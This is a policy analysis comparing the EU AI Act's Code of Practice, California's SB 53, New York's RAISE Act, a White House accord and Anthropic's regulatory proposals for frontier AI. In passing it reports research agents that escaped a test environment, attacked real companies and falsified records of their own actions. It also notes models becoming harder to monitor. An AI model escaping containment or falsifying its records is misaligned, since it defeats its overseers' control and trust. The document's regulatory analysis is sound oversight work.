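After release, the company keeps looking for harm through user reports, bug bounties and other monitoring. If its model contributes to a serious incident, or the company reasonably suspects that it did, the company must send an initial report within a fixed number of days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

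| Incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | "not later than two days" |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the weights | "not later than five days" |
| A person's death | "not later than 10 days" |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | "not later than 15 days" |

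The company must update an unresolved case "at least every four weeks" and send a final report "not later than 60 days" after resolving it.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July 2026, a week after it ended, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. EU officials quoted by Euronext said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July, so it appears to have met that deadline. However, a company that overlooks its own alerts, as OpenAI did in May and June, also delays the deadline for its report.

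### Products the provider does not build

The EU set duties for models partly because one model can end up in many products. According to a recital in the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter applies to providers of models "and not AI systems". Under the same recital, providers should still consider the system around the model, because the model's effects depend on it. This includes the system's design, its other software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as providers can reasonably foresee them.

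Suppose the imagined company's customers could connect its model to software that designs proteins. The company must evaluate the model with comparable tools if it plans for such use, or if it knows that customers use similar models this way and cannot rule out the same use of its own. It must state its assumptions about how others will use the model, and update its report if that use changes materially. If the company sells its own chatbot, it must also monitor how the model behaves in the chatbot.

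A provider can still miss a dangerous combination that only a customer knows about. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to make it easier for customers and other companies to report incidents. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report suspected breaches by its provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

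Most of the detailed rules for high-risk products will not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, not until August 2028. The Commission can already act against the provider of the model behind an exam-marking tool, but the tool's maker does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

### Outside evaluators and "similarly safe" models

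Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but the Code requires the imagined company to have qualified ones test its model before release. They must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, the company may continue without them but must allow for the added uncertainty.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and usually may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR lacked such protection when it reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

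These rules predate the break-ins of 2026, and one of them can conflict with the precautions that followed. A provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's permission. This protects the test's independence, since the provider could otherwise train its model on the questions. But under Anthropic's new conditions for internet access, Anthropic must be able to stop an outside test that exceeds its limits, so the evaluator may have to agree to some monitoring.

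A company can skip the outside evaluations if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well, which is normally possible only if the model is its own. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm.

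The exemption spares companies from repeating expensive tests on minor variants. But a model that qualifies may later become a reference itself if it has completed its own risk assessment. Each model in a series could then be slightly more capable than the last without any outside evaluation. The company would still have to compare each model with its fixed tiers, which limits how much capability could increase across the series.

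### Open-weight and modified models

The Act exempts free, open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model must therefore go through the same assessment. It has to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards, much as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. The Code's suggested measures include withholding the weights at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. If the risk later becomes unacceptable, the Code requires the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but the provider cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

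The security duties end when the company publishes the weights. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This second exemption makes sense if a thief could get a better model for free. However, the Code does not specify how to compare the two models when the company's is weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous subject. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models.

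A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider with its own duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission set the usual threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. For the imagined model, the modification would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ calculations.

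This spares thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's danger. Someone can undo a model's refusal training with a tiny fraction of the threshold computation, and under the guidelines they would not become the provider of a new model, even if the altered copy were much more dangerous. The original provider has to anticipate such changes when it decides whether to publish the weights.

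### Who signed and who refused

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, calling the copyright rules an overreach. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Some of the Code's measures, including the use of outside evaluators, are indeed more specific than Article 55. The Commission replied that the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign still has all the duties in the Act, but it must show by other means that it meets them and may face more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

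Signing the Code does not prove that a provider has met its legal obligations. The chapter states at the start that even following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines during the first year the duties applied. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

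The Commission began enforcement in August by asking more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and training, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes this as the first use of the new powers. The requests covered protection against theft by people or AI systems, access for outside evaluators, how companies responded to those evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release (Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*).

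OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins. The office judged the documents insufficient and formally requested more, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand for information on 9 October. By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

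On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. An investigation would not in itself mean that either company had broken the law.

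### The dispute over the research exemption

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and separately excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On a plain reading, these exclusions favour OpenAI and Anthropic, because the break-ins happened during tests and OpenAI never intended to sell its research model.

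People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. If the exemption covered all testing, much of that requirement would have no effect. The Code also covers a model's whole life, including the period before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

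The answer may depend on which model was tested and when. The exemption for testing applies before a model is on the market, so it gives little protection to tests of a model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. If OpenAI's research model shared such a run with a product sold in the EU, the Commission could argue that the tests were part of that product's development. OpenAI would have a stronger case if the research model came from a separate run.

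Article 2 also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The exclusion could apply to OpenAI's test because its agents attacked real companies, but the test fits the definition poorly because OpenAI had meant them to stay in an isolated environment.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had already warned that researchers outside the exemptions must follow the same rules as companies such as Google and Anthropic, and that the Act can apply to people working outside the EU. A broad reading of the exemption would protect university research, but it would also leave the most capable unreleased models largely outside the Act. The Commission could limit this effect by focusing on what a test revealed about models already on the market, including weaknesses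 in a provider's monitoring and security.

### Too heavy or too vague

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act, including the duties for general-purpose models, for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European business. Google signed the Code but warned that it could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

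The Code probably places a moderate added burden on the largest developers. They were already testing for dangerous abilities and writing safety policies, so it mainly adds deadlines, outside evaluations and fuller disclosure to officials. Smaller companies may give less detail in their Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for help. The drafters feared that the threshold would come to cover hundreds of ordinary models, and the burden would be harder to justify if it did.

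Others doubt that the rules are firm enough. Many of the Code's measures must be "appropriate", which the drafters define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A provider sets its own risk limits and may describe a risk in words rather than numbers, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about similar models and both claim to comply. The drafters argue that the science is changing too quickly for fixed methods. They require many measures to be at least "state of the art", which lets the AI Office compare a company's work with the best available. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge testing and security, but it does not determine how much risk society should accept.

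The Code can therefore be both burdensome and vague. A company may have to produce hundreds of pages of evidence, while the regulator has no clear standard for rejecting them. In an open letter supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three European organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market.

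EU officials say the law is strong enough because companies that do not assess and reduce risks face large fines or bans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Those penalties deter less if officials cannot tell when a company's assessment is wrong. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. The unit enforcing the rules had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gives a similar number for those working on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts supports them, but the August requests alone went to more than 30 companies.

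## California's SB 53 and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, a statute on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. President Donald Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 is an attempt to put those recommendations into law. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

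*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting the original training run and any later training the developer adds. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ (DLA Piper, 2025).

Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This threshold exempts small companies from those duties, but it also exempts a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and sold little. In its June proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggested also covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, so the law's scope will probably change, according to the National Law Review.

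### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

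- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

On this wording, a cyberattack that a criminal closely directs with a model's help does not appear to count.

The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, which protections it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

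Every developer of covered models, large or small, must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new one. Small developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. This requirement can apply to models such as Anthropic's internal Model 2.

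SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework it publishes under the law, but not its separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Even if Anthropic had put its original promise to pause in its compliance framework, the law would have let it drop the promise by publishing the new text and its reasons.

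### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

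Under the first definition, a developer therefore does not have to report the theft of its weights until someone is hurt. This is a serious weakness, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model. The EU's Code of Practice requires a report on the theft itself within five days. Anthropic's June proposal would also count any theft of weights as an incident.

Most of the break-ins during testing in 2026 would probably not have counted either, because they caused no known injuries. The fourth definition might cover OpenAI's agents, some of which falsified records of their own actions. That would depend partly on whether a test of hacking ability is also a test designed to elicit deception.

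A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records law, but the office must produce an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

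Developers may not retaliate against certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

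These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Anthropic's June proposal would also protect contractors. The warning to the company about the misused API key came from an outsider.

Only the attorney general can sue for breaches of the publication, reporting and framework duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum for a very large company can be more than a thousand times as much.

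### A duty to keep one's own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and protections but does not set a minimum level of safety for models. No official approves the thresholds or protections, and the attorney general cannot penalise a company merely because its framework is weak. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls this "a foundational but limited regulatory regime" and asks whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

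Precise promises are also riskier for a company than vague ones. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. If a framework under SB 53 set such a deadline, missing it could lead to a fine, but a company that had promised only to test "regularly" would not have broken its promise with the same delay.

Even a clear breach may go unnoticed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

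The law still improves on voluntary policies. A company now faces legal risk if it ignores its own framework, and it cannot weaken the framework without giving a public explanation that critics can examine. The legislature also had little agreed science to support a stricter standard when it passed the bill. That is a reasonable defence of a first law, but it does not solve the problem of companies setting their own standards too low.

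### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on large developers. The bill text from the New York State Senate required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol in place before releasing a model, and to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use plus five years. California requires companies to keep redacted material for five years. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

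Congress could override both laws, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The White House has proposed a national framework that would pre-empt state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that federal legislation had largely stalled. The state laws therefore still stand in December 2026.

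The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would address SB 53's main omission. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026), the bill would create a similar duty to publish and follow a framework, but a new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents and license independent organisations to check compliance.

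### The White House accord

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord recommends:

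1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

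The second layer could catch failures that better safeguards cannot. For example, a team assigned to test every route to the model might have noticed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. The fourth layer could help in cases like OpenAI's, where leaders missed the significance of early warnings. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

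The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The four layers do not specify how much an auditor may see, what level of risk is too high, or what happens to a company that ignores its auditor's findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

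The administration presents the accord's voluntary nature as a strength. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. An accord can also take effect much faster than a statute, and this one covers controls inside the company that SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer's framework.

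Basu describes the accord less favourably, as formalising self-regulation in response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own.

Anthropic has given the fullest public account of what it has done since the accord. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to the company similar to an employee's. They could find evidence that a company has left out of its reports. However, Anthropic had committed to this before the accord. The accord does not require signatories to publish their auditors' findings, so the public cannot readily tell whether it has changed what the others do.

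### Who carries the duty

| | SB 53 | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who carries the duty | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | The six signatories | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those with systemic risk |
| Main duty for the most capable models | Publish a framework and follow it | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
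| Who can enforce it | California's attorney general | Nobody | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three place the duty on the company that develops the model. A firm that only builds a tutoring app on another company's model has no duties under SB 53 or the accord, though the EU will apply separate rules to some products from December 2027.

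### Amodei's five principles

Amodei now wants Congress to go much further than SB 53 or the accord. On 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its release pause, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law. As Stanton reports them, they are:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
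2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help develop its successors.
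5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the fourth principle, waiting 14 days after training each model before using it for research on more capable ones. If training took no time, this rule would still allow 26 generations a year (365 ÷ 14), so it would slow progress noticeably only if automated research became far faster than it is now. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

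The fifth principle would be harder to write into law, because limiting the pace of progress requires measuring it. METR's October assessment of Anthropic showed how uncertain such measurements still are.

Amodei argues that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since one careless company is enough to endanger the public. But Anthropic would also be subject to these rules and has commercial interests in their design. In September, Karpf (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry-wide limit could help the leader keep its position, but it would also cost the leader revenue. The heads of two rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, responded favourably to Amodei's first essay.

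Critics gained a stronger reason for suspicion in October, when Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have pre-empted some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. In June, Anthropic had opposed pre-empting state laws without a rigorous federal law and had suggested pooled or government funding for evaluators.

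Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. For example, the jailbreak that led the government to suspend Fable 5 in June would very probably not have met the draft's test of imminent catastrophe. The high bar matched Anthropic's interests and its stated objection to arbitrary orders.

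Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it is asking for. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The November principles would let the government block a model for any "unacceptable risk to the public", a much broader power, though they are an outline and not a bill.

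Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the new proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to prioritize AI legislation. Cohen expects the Trump administration to veto any such law and doubts that enough Republicans would help override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats because they have seen the consequences of inaction.
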